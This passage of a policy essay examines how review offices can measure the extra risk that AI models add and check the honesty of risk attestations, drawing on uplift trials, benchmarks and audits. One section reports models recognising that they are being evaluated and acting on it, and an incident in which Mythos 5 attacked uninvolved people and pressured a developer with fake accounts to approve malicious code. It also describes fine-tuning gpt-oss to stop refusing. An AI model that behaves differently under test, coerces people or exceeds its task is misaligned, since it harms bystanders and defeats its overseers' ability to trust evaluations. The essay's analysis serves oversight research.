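Precisely worded questions can miss risks, as the workshop participants recognised. One wanted a list of dangerous organisms for guidance but feared that anything missing from it would become "automatically okay". Greene and colleagues' four projects show how this could happen. None involved an organism, toxin or experiment on the official lists, so competent reviewers would all have answered no to "Is this on the list?", and all four projects would have escaped mandatory review.

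Language models can be just as consistently wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models that judge which of two answers is better. Two gave highly repeatable verdicts, with a reliability above 0.95, but favoured an answer because of its position, a bias that asking again would not have removed. The worse of the two, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

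Adding a second model may not help much. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* reports that models agreed with one another on 76.8% of difficult ethical questions and physicians agreed with one another on 55.9%, but models and physicians agreed on only 57.9%. The models' greater consistency hardly brought them closer to the physicians, and neither group's answers to such questions can serve as the truth. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reviewers not to accept high agreement between models as sufficient evidence that their judgements are valid.

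When the human experts assessed the four projects in 2021, they gave the cockroach fungus the lowest average risk, 1.60, and every expert who assessed it agreed that the team could continue. iGEM regards that project as a near miss because the team had added a genetic kill switch but hadn't addressed the possibility that someone might use its methods on other pathogens. The project had led iGEM to introduce new rules for such work in 2019, but the experts' reading material left out iGEM's assessment of it. That assessment doesn't prove that the experts were wrong, since the near-miss label may reflect a gap in the competition's procedures more than the danger of the fungus. But if they were wrong, a larger panel would not have helped, and an office that measured only agreement would have counted the review as a success.

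## Can added risk be measured before the decision?

Even if every reviewer understands "How much does this project add?" the same way, someone still has to answer it. AI developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so asking about marginal uplift is useful only if someone can produce a believable estimate in that time.

The table lists the kinds of evidence that a reviewer may receive, roughly from the quickest to the slowest.

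| Evidence | How someone gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Specialists estimate how much the system would help an attacker. | They may all be wrong in the same direction. |
| Benchmark scores | The system answers a fixed set of questions. | Nobody has to put the answers to use. |
| Comparison with existing models | Testers give the new model and public models the same questions. | Testers may try harder with one model than with another. |
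| Randomised trial | People attempt a task, some with the system and some without it. | It takes months and usually has few participants. |

In the best test so far, experts overestimated how much AI would help beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with dual-use laboratory work. A companion study asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events, to predict the result. They expected 12% of beginners to succeed without AI and 27% with it. In the trial, 6.6% succeeded without AI and 5.2% with it.

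Benchmarks were most useful when models did badly on them. A low score was good evidence of safety, because a model that knew less virology than a virologist probably couldn't replace one. But by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). In April 2026, an unreleased model beat every human expert's score on knowledge tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. High scores are weaker evidence of danger than low scores were of safety, because a person still has to carry out the work.

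Benchmarks can also lose their value in the same way as capability thresholds. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but some difficult ones still are, and models have recently improved most on those. A developer should therefore report how its model did on the tasks that earlier models failed, instead of one overall score.

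### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial applies the method of a drug trial to an AI system. The researchers:

1. recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about, such as beginners with no laboratory training
2. assign each person at random either to a group that may use the system or to a control group that may not
3. give both groups the same task, time and equipment
4. ask assessors who don't know which group a person belongs to whether that person succeeded
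5. compare the success rates.

Random assignment makes it likely that the groups start out about equally skilled. The baseline is whatever the control group is allowed to use. If that is a search engine, the comparison shows what the system adds to a world without AI. Giving the control group last year's model instead shows how much the new system adds to that model.

Researchers report the result in several ways that are easy to confuse. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 17% with it, the difference is 12 percentage points and the ratio is 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4. The odds ratio is (0.17 ÷ 0.83) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) = 3.9. Each figure should come with a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

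### What the trials in biology found

The early trials tested written plans. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, asked 36 people with varied experience to plan a biological attack, and found little difference between those with a language model and those with only the internet. However, the participants used public models, which often refused to help. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 that year used a research version that refused less, and involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher for biologists with AI than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies are now out of date because the models they tested were much weaker than today's.

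Anthropic has since run its own planning trials. Those in 2025 found a notable benefit for beginners, which contributed to the company's decision to protect Claude Opus 4 more strictly. The best plan in one of these trials still contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Uplift trials up to then had as few as 8 to 10 participants, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial with 33 biologists with doctorates. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference, but the assessors again found no plan fully workable.

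Zhang and colleagues gave 57 beginners eight sets of difficult biology questions that they could answer at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% (odds ratio 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was therefore about 3.4 times as high with AI; the paper's "4.16× more accurate" is the odds ratio. Beginners with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, but often did worse than the models alone, so they were not getting all the help the models could give.

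AI made no clear difference on one set, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Everyone had received the most important published paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this gave the control group most of what AI would have provided. Researchers can therefore measure a large uplift or none from the same model, depending on what they give the control group.

Hong and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 beginners worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and the 77 in the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

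Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the control group. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI seemed to help more with single tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% in the control group, although chance could explain that gap (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

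AI therefore probably helped these beginners a little. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment.

### How a trial can miss a doubling

Suppose AI doubles a beginner's chance of success from 5% to 10%. The table shows how likely trials of different sizes are to find a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% threshold.

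| People in each group | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | Under 1% |
| 75 | 3.75 | 7.5 | About 20% |
| 435 | 21.75 | 43.5 | About 80% |

If the true success rate is 5% in one group and 10% in the other, a trial with ten people in each group has a 21% chance that nobody succeeds (0.95¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰). Even with 75 people in each group, about four trials in five would fail to detect the doubling. A developer would need 870 participants in total to have a good chance of detecting it.

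Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect. The observed rates were much lower, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, explains that when only about 6% of people succeed, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

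"No significant difference" therefore does not mean "no uplift". The planners had expected AI to add about 22 percentage points to the success rate. The results are consistent with anything from a decrease of about 10 points to an increase of 7, so an effect that large is very unlikely under these conditions. But the planners had also expected AI to make success 2.15 times as likely, which is within the interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial did not rule out a doubling of a low success rate. A reviewer who reads only that the result was "not significant" would learn neither of these things.

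A success rate also doesn't show why people failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose materials before starting the laboratory work, and the original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly. The notebooks suggested that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). Wrong advice from the models, as well as a lack of practical skill, seems to have held the beginners back. That makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because it is easier to give beginners better advice than to give them laboratory practice.

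### A marginal question that OpenAI answered with data

A developer can also estimate the risk a model adds without recruiting participants, by testing it against models that are already public. OpenAI did this before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company examined whether attackers could retrain the larger model until it reached OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

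Both questions concern what an attacker could turn the model into, so testing the version OpenAI planned to publish would not have answered them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore made the most dangerous version they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then to do as well as possible in biology and in hacking exercises.

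Overall, this version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues also compared it on biology with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. It matched or slightly beat the best of them on three of OpenAI's four tests and was significantly ahead on the fourth. In outside tests it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, which contributed to its decision to release the model.

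This assessment answers the question of added risk well. It names the baseline, assumes a capable attacker and reports the size of the difference. Its main flaw is that Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models in the same way, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. But that error exaggerates the difference between gpt-oss and its rivals, which makes the conclusion that gpt-oss adds little risk more believable. A larger gap in the evidence is that no person tried to use the model to do anything. The assessment shows that gpt-oss had little more knowledge than its rivals, and OpenAI inferred from this that it would give an attacker little more help.

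The answer also applied only to August 2025. Wallace and colleagues judged then that the best models were still well below expert human attackers in cybersecurity. A year later, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. The open models in the comparison are no longer the right baseline for a new release, and the baseline now includes gpt-oss. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss can apply training methods that didn't exist when OpenAI tested it, and OpenAI can't make the release decision again with what it knows now.

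### What DualChem measures

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, the US government's AI centre, and published in October. Chemistry experts wrote the questions so that either a student with a failed experiment or someone planning harm might ask them. Scale AI tested more than 30 models and also measured how much AI helped people.

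People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and about 48% with it, a difference of 16 points and a ratio of 1.5. This result is useful because most trials have tested complete beginners, and people with some training may be more able to do harm. The average model scored about 50% alone and the best about 67%, so people using AI again seem to have done worse than the AI could by itself. The announcement gives neither the number of participants nor an interval for the uplift, and reviewers would need both before relying on the 16 points. The questions are also a proxy, since answering them correctly doesn't show that a person could make anything.

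DualChem also tests whether models recognise possible misuse and act on it. Models often identified a question as potentially dual-use but gave a substantive answer anyway, and their recognition of risk was only weakly associated with refusal. Some of those answers may be appropriate, because a model that refused every ambiguous question would be useless to the student. The models' severity ratings are more worrying because they matched expert judgements only weakly, which suggests that the models could identify sensitive subjects but couldn't reliably identify dangerous questions.

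On a review form, "Does the model recognise dual-use requests?" is therefore nearly as uninformative as "Could this be misused?" A better question would be "What share of harmful requests does the model refuse, and what share of similar harmless requests does it refuse?"

### Results that arrive too late

The laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Developers released four new leading models while it was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. By November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues had found that current models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes that had misled participants. The best evidence about beginners in a laboratory therefore comes from models that people have largely stopped using.

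Cybersecurity trials have the same delay. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, so any uplift participants got came from models at least seven months older than GPT-6 Astra.

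Control groups without AI are also getting harder to recruit. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that more and more software developers were declining to join a trial because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate its effect. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving every participant a model. Participants using Claude Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task was to make a training program run faster, but biologists could use the same design to measure how much more a new model helps than the previous one.

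METR published a proposal for dealing with the delay, written by someone who worked on the laboratory trial. Independent teams would run a large trial about every six months, and developers would use the results to check what scores on their quicker benchmarks mean. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing an additional model in the same trial is fairly cheap. Developers would build safeguards in advance, because building them also takes months, and tighten them if a trial showed more uplift than expected.

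The proposal is sensible for models that run on a developer's own servers. As its author acknowledges, it doesn't work when a release can't be undone or when the harm that might occur between two trials would be intolerable.

### What answer a form should accept

Few projects can wait for a trial of their own, so a form that required one would mostly receive reasons for not having run it. The form should accept an estimate from any of the four kinds of evidence, as long as the applicant states which kind it is and how uncertain the estimate is. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends stating the harmful outcome, who the attacker is and what tools they already have, which obstacle the model removes, and how removing it changes the speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise involved. The form should also ask for the date, the model versions and the number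 of people or attempts behind the estimate.

These invented answers would all be acceptable, although they should lead to different decisions.

| Project | Answer | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling tutor | "None. It uses an unmodified public model and adds no data, training or tools." | Checks the project's settings and approves it |
| Hacking agent for a bank's testing team | "It broke into 18 of 40 test networks. The public model alone broke into 6 of 40. The difference is 30 points, with a 95% interval of 11 to 49." | Treats the uplift as real and looks at users and safeguards |
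| Pathogen-design model with downloadable weights | "Not known. Nobody has compared it with existing tools." | Holds back the weights until someone has |

The tutor's developer doesn't need an experiment, but the bank's team needs one and can run it because testing on computer networks takes less time than recruiting people. "Not known" has to be an acceptable answer, since applicants who aren't allowed to give it will invent a number. For a model on the developer's own servers, that answer might lead to a limited release with close monitoring.

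When an answer includes an interval, the reviewer should compare its upper end with the most added risk the office will tolerate. The laboratory trial's best estimate was slightly below zero, but the upper end of its interval was about seven points, so it would not satisfy an office with a limit of two points. This rule also removes an incentive to run tiny trials. A developer that tests ten people will probably find no significant difference, but the interval will be too wide for the result to serve as proof of safety.

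## Are the answers true, and does anyone check?

In the example of the bank's hacking agent, the testing team reported that the agent broke into 18 of 40 test networks. The reviewer has only the team's word for that. The team built the agent, wants to use it and chose the networks. It could have lowered the number without lying by choosing harder networks.

Most screens depend on answers from people who could lose by answering honestly. Under the American life-science policy of July 2026, for example, answering "no" sends the proposal on to the funder, "potentially" can bring months of extra review, and "yes" rules out federal money. The scientist knows the experiment best but also has the most to lose from an honest "yes." The institution certifies the application, but it would lose the grant too.

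### Mistakes, convenient readings and lies

Suppose a form asks, "Could the agent cause serious disruption outside the test network?" Three engineers with dangerous agents all answer no.

Anna makes an honest mistake, because she believes that a firewall cuts her agent off from the internet and doesn't know that a colleague opened a connection last week. Ben knows about his agent's connection but decides that taking a few websites offline for an hour wouldn't be "serious". He might have decided otherwise if the websites had been his own. This is motivated reading, in which a person interprets a vague question in the way that gives the convenient answer, often sincerely. Carl lies by answering that his agent couldn't do lasting damage when he knows it could.

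All three give the same answer on the form, but each problem needs a different remedy. Anna would have found her mistake if the form had asked for the result of a test in which the agent tried to reach an outside machine. Ben needs a question without the word "serious", such as whether the agent can send any command to a machine that the bank doesn't own. Threatening him with a penalty would do little, because he doesn't think he is lying and could defend his reading afterwards. A penalty might deter Carl if he thought someone would check. The more precise question would also make his lie easier to prove.

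The American policy leaves people like Ben plenty of room for interpretation because it doesn't define how large a "substantial risk" is. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording could complicate the rules instead of clarifying them.

### What the penalties can deter

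Under the United States government's policy, a scientist who deliberately gives a false no in the written attestation can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. The government may treat a scientist's violation as the institution's own, which gives the institution a reason to check before it certifies anything. Funding recipients must also confirm that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue over a false answer under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

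The same five-year maximum applies to scientists who fail to recognise and report that their work has unexpectedly become dangerous. This encourages people like Anna to check their work more carefully. But an honest scientist can face the same penalty as a liar, so funders should probably reserve the maximum for deliberate falsehoods.

How well a penalty deters lying depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose an honest answer would delay a project by three months, and a scientist caught lying would lose all funding for 60 months. The expected penalty exceeds the delay once the chance of being caught is above 3 ÷ 60 = 5%. If the honest answer would instead end a three-year project, the scientist would lose 36 months of work by telling the truth, so the chance of being caught would have to exceed 36 ÷ 60 = 60%. The threat is therefore more likely to deter scientists whose projects would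 probably survive review than those whose projects most need stopping.

The national review body may randomly audit up to 25% of all negative attestations each year, but it could audit none and still comply with the policy. Auditing the full 25% would be enough to deter the first scientist if auditors recognised most false answers, but not the second. Other things also discourage lying, such as the risk to a scientist's reputation. Funding agencies must also review every attestation for proposals they are considering and look for dangerous research that applicants haven't identified.

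### Why someone has to examine the noes

Random audits do more than deter lies. They are also the only dependable way to find out how many dangerous projects a screen misses.

Doctors call the underlying problem verification bias. It arises when only patients who test positive get the more thorough test that establishes whether they are ill. A review office has the same problem if it examines only the projects whose teams answer yes. Every dangerous project it knows about will then have a yes answer, so its records will show a sensitivity of 100% no matter how many dangerous projects it missed.

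Suppose an office receives 10,200 attestations in a year, of which 200 are yes and 10,000 are no. Reviewers find that 30 of the projects with a yes are dangerous and 170 are safe. The office audits 2,500 of the no answers at random and finds that 5 are wrong, a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, about 20 of the 10,000 are wrong, including about 15 that nobody audited.

| What the office counts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
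|---|---|---|
| Only projects that answered yes | 30 ÷ 30 = 100% | 0 ÷ 170 = 0% |
| Those projects and the 2,500 audited ones | 30 ÷ 35 = 86% | 2,495 ÷ 2,665 = 94% |
| Those projects and all 10,000 noes, estimated from the audit | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% | 9,980 ÷ 10,150 = 98% |

The middle row shows the result of an easy mistake. The office examined every yes but only a quarter of the noes, so each wrong no it found represents four. If the office counts each one only once, it will think it catches 86% of dangerous projects when it catches about 60%.

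Even 60% is rough because it depends on only five wrong answers. The 95% interval for the total number of wrong noes is roughly 6 to 47, so the sensitivity could be from about 39% (30 ÷ 77) to 83% (30 ÷ 36), though the office still knows much more than it did before the audit.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors are right. If they recognise only half of the wrong answers, the five they found imply 40 in total, and the sensitivity falls to 43%. Auditors who read the same form as the original reviewer may easily miss that many, so they need other evidence, such as laboratory notebooks or network logs. Auditors can also raise false alarms. If they wrongly condemned one safe project in 500, they would report five "wrong" answers among 2,500 truthful ones. Someone else should therefore re-examine each of the five before the office uses them in an estimate or punishes anyone.

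An office can catch more dangerous projects by auditing some groups more heavily. Suppose 15 of the 20 wrong answers come from 1,000 projects whose systems can reach live networks. If the office audits all 1,000 and a random 1,500 of the remaining 9,000, it does the same amount of work but finds all 15 and, on average, about one of the other five. It can still estimate the total by counting each wrong answer it finds in the second group six times. If it audited only the projects that looked suspicious, it could not estimate how many it had missed elsewhere.

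A small institution can't learn much from its own audits. If nine of its 100 "no" answers were wrong, an audit of 25 would still have a 7% chance of finding none of them. Measuring sensitivity requires pooling results from many institutions, which the American system makes possible by having a single national body do the audits. But the policy only requires that body to publish a yearly account of its recommendations, not its audit results, and outsiders can't calculate sensitivity without those results.

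### How far implementation has got

Agencies have begun to implement the policy, but the audits have probably not produced results yet. The policy's deadlines are counted from July 20, 2026.

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 | Agencies set up the national review body |
| November 17, 2026 | Agencies issue guidance to research institutions |
| January 16, 2027 | Institutions set up review committees, and agencies add the new terms to grants and contracts |

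NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told the agency's staff and researchers to study the policy in detail and promised guidance within the 120 days allowed. It is unclear whether the agencies met the October and November deadlines. The guidance matters a great deal for honest answers because it could supply the definitions and examples the policy lacks.

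### Meta's instant decisions

Meta has gone further than most organisations in relying on applicants' answers. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported that internal documents obtained by NPR showed Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Until then, human assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users.

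Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and the requirements the team has to meet, and before launch the team itself verifies that it has met them. Humans still review some projects, for example when a project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback, but human review is no longer the default.

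Meta evaluates its product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Zvika Krieger, its director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have no incentive to prioritize privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content.

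Meta's reply leaves two problems. Whether a project counts as low-risk or novel depends largely on what the product team says about it, so a team that overlooks a risk may also keep its project away from the people who would have noticed it. The value of the audits also depends on what the auditors check. If a team wrongly answers that a feature won't collect children's data, the AI system may reach the correct decision for the answers it received. An auditor who only compares that decision with the questionnaire will miss the error, but might find it by looking at the feature's code.

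Meta continued with the change. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), citing The New York Times, reported in October 2025 that the company had cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team. In a memo to staff, Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for products, said that the move away from manual reviews had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". In the company's own account the following March, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) wrote that AI now fills in much of the paperwork, scans product proposals for problems during development and usually does a first pass, while experts double-check for accuracy. Meta carries out tens of thousands of these reviews a year.

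This may be an improvement, because a system that draws its answers from a product's code and plans depends less on what the team chooses to disclose, and it can look at every project. But a busy team may accept pre-filled answers without reading them. Protti's account gives no error rates or audit results, so it doesn't show whether the new process catches more dangerous products than the old one. A published audit of a few hundred randomly chosen low-risk decisions, checked against the products themselves, would be much better evidence.

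Outsiders who check AI developers also depend heavily on the developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that people are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and propose four levels of assurance for outside audits. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report also depended on the company, because Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic made no redactions.

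### When the model recognises the test

The evidence for some answers comes from the model's behaviour. A developer who answers no to "Does the model try to get around its restrictions?" has usually tested the model in situations where it could do so and watched what it did. That evidence is weaker if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute on December 2, warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

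The 96% figure doesn't mean that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. A perfectly safe model might notice tests just as often. What matters is how often a dangerous model would change its behaviour when it suspected one. Suppose a safe model passes a test 98% of the time, a dangerous one that suspects nothing passes 20% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If the model suspects a test in 96% of cases, the results are:

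| When a dangerous model suspects a test, it hides its behaviour | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 0.20 | 2.2% |
| A quarter of the time | 39% | 0.40 | 4.3% |
| Always | 97% | 0.99 | 9.9% |

In the last row, passing the test is almost worthless as evidence. Running thousands more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the model would recognise those too.

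Nobody has shown which row is closest to the truth for Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Some of those choices may have been harmless. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether newer models behave better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated.

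A developer could look only at the cases where the model didn't consider whether it was in a test, but if it considers this in 96% of cases, only 40 out of 1,000 remain. If the model misbehaved in none of those 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could still be as high as about 7%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 had counted. The 40 cases may also be unusual in other ways, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

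Developers shouldn't use the same logic to dismiss bad results, on the grounds that the model knew nobody would be hurt. During the institute's own testing in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with its task, and used fake accounts to press a developer into approving malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later simulated the incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), they found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that the situation was simulated.

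When a model gets a clean result, the closest equivalent to auditing a negative attestation is examining a random sample of the model's work in real use. This requires some form of release first, so a cautious developer would start with a small, reversible one. The sample should include work the model does inside the company.

A reviewer can also prefer answers that don't depend on the model's behaviour. "The agent did not attack outside machines in our tests" is weak evidence if the agent recognised the tests. "The test network has no connection to outside machines" is stronger evidence, because an engineer can check the cables and the firewall, which work the same way during an inspection as at any other time. A capable enough agent may still find a flaw in the firewall.

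## How to word and test a set of questions

An engineer will check the cables and the firewall only if a question mentions them. Nearly every team will answer yes to "Is the test environment adequately isolated?", including a team that has forgotten about an open connection. Survey researchers have studied for decades how wording changes answers, but their respondents are mostly members of the public with little to gain from any particular answer. We can therefore learn more from the findings about honest misunderstanding than about applicants who read a question in the way that suits them.

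### Four wording faults

"Could the system help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network?" is two questions with one space for the answer. If the applicant answers yes, the reviewer won't know which danger to examine, and an applicant who is thinking about weapons may forget about networks. In two randomised experiments, Menold (2020), in *Double Barreled Questions*, compared such questions with questions about only one thing. The answers differed, and at least one of the single versions was more valid. Menold concluded that people may answer one half and disregard the other. Respondents spent no longer on the double questions.

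Splitting a question doesn't always improve it. *Don't Keep It Too Simple* describes an experiment in which 2,234 people answered either a standard personality questionnaire or a simplified version. The simplified version cut 29 of the 60 items to a single idea and put another 26 into plainer language. The new items were no more reliable, and they distinguished less clearly between personality traits. For instance, "can be cold and uncaring" became "can be cold", which is vaguer because "uncaring" had helped to explain "cold". A review form should ask about weapons and network attacks separately, because they are different dangers that need different experts, but it should keep any words that make a question's meaning clear.

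Words such as "possible" and "likely" mean different things even to professionals who use them every day. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 19 Scottish avalanche forecasters how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering was "possible". Answers ranged from 2 to 50 for "possible", from 8 to 64 for "likely", and from 28 to 90 for "very likely", so one forecaster's "very likely" was less probable than another's "possible". Ten of the 19 took "likely" to mean 50 slopes or fewer. Ebert and colleagues suggest that some forecasters may regard even a 10% chance as high when the outcome could kill someone. Reviewers thinking about a catastrophe may do the same.

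Official definitions don't reliably correct how people interpret probability words. European drug labels use "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) combined studies of how lay people interpret the word and found an average of 10%, at least 100 times as high. Averages in single studies ranged from 7% to 21% for "rare" and from 34% to 71% for "common". In *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, "remote" had a higher average rating than "unlikely" (25 out of 100, against 21) but a lower median.

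A glossary at the back of the form that translates probability words into numbers won't help much. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people given such a table misread the words only slightly less often, and *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that people often ignore such guidelines. The number therefore belongs in the question itself, as in "Is there at least a 1 in 100 chance that...?"

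Asking what a system could possibly do may also prompt the reviewer to imagine the worst case, which looks much the same for most general-purpose systems. Juanchich et al. found that people asked to describe a "possible" outcome most often chose an extreme one.

Asking for numbers makes disagreements visible, but the answers can still be wrong. At the "considerable" danger level, the forecasters estimated on average that 41.5 slopes in 100 would avalanche, while an earlier analysis suggests that 1 in 100 is a reasonable upper limit. Members of the public also gave lower estimates when Ebert and colleagues asked for a number of slopes rather than a percentage. An office should therefore use one format throughout and, where it can, ask for something a reviewer can count.

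Another fault is asking people to agree with a statement. Survey respondents tend to agree whatever the statement is, a habit called acquiescence bias. DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, reviewed research on answer scales and found that direct questions, such as "How good or bad is your health?", produce better data than questions like "Do you agree that your health is good?" A review form that contains both "The project has adequate safeguards: agree or disagree?" and "Could the project cause harm?" will produce errors in both directions, because the first question pushes people towards calling the project safe and the second towards calling it dangerous.

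An office can measure this bias by giving half its reviewers the statement "The agent can reach outside machines" and the other half "The agent cannot reach outside machines". Suppose 40% of the first group agree and 20% of the second disagree, although both answers mean the same thing. If the tendency to agree is equally strong in both groups, the unbiased figure is the midpoint, 30%, and the bias is 10 percentage points.

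The last fault is leaving out the reference point. "Is the system highly capable?" might mean compared with last year's models, with a student or with a professional. DeCastellarnau's review found that answer scales with fixed reference points, such as "never" and "always", give better measurements, and that without them people use different scales. This research is about answer labels, so it supports naming a baseline in a question only by analogy. The review found no clear evidence on whether vague labels such as "often" make survey data worse overall, even though people interpret them differently.

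A form can also supply a reference point by accident, because people may take the middle of a set of ranges to be normal. An applicant who sees "under 100 users", "100 to 10,000" and "over 10,000" may conclude that a few thousand is unremarkable. It is better to ask for the number of users.

### Patterns for uplift, intent and context

A question about uplift needs five pieces of information, and leaving out any of them lets two applicants answer different questions.

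| What to specify | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "a bad actor" | "someone who can program but has no security training" |
| Harmful task | "cyber harm" | "break into a company network like the 40 in our test set" |
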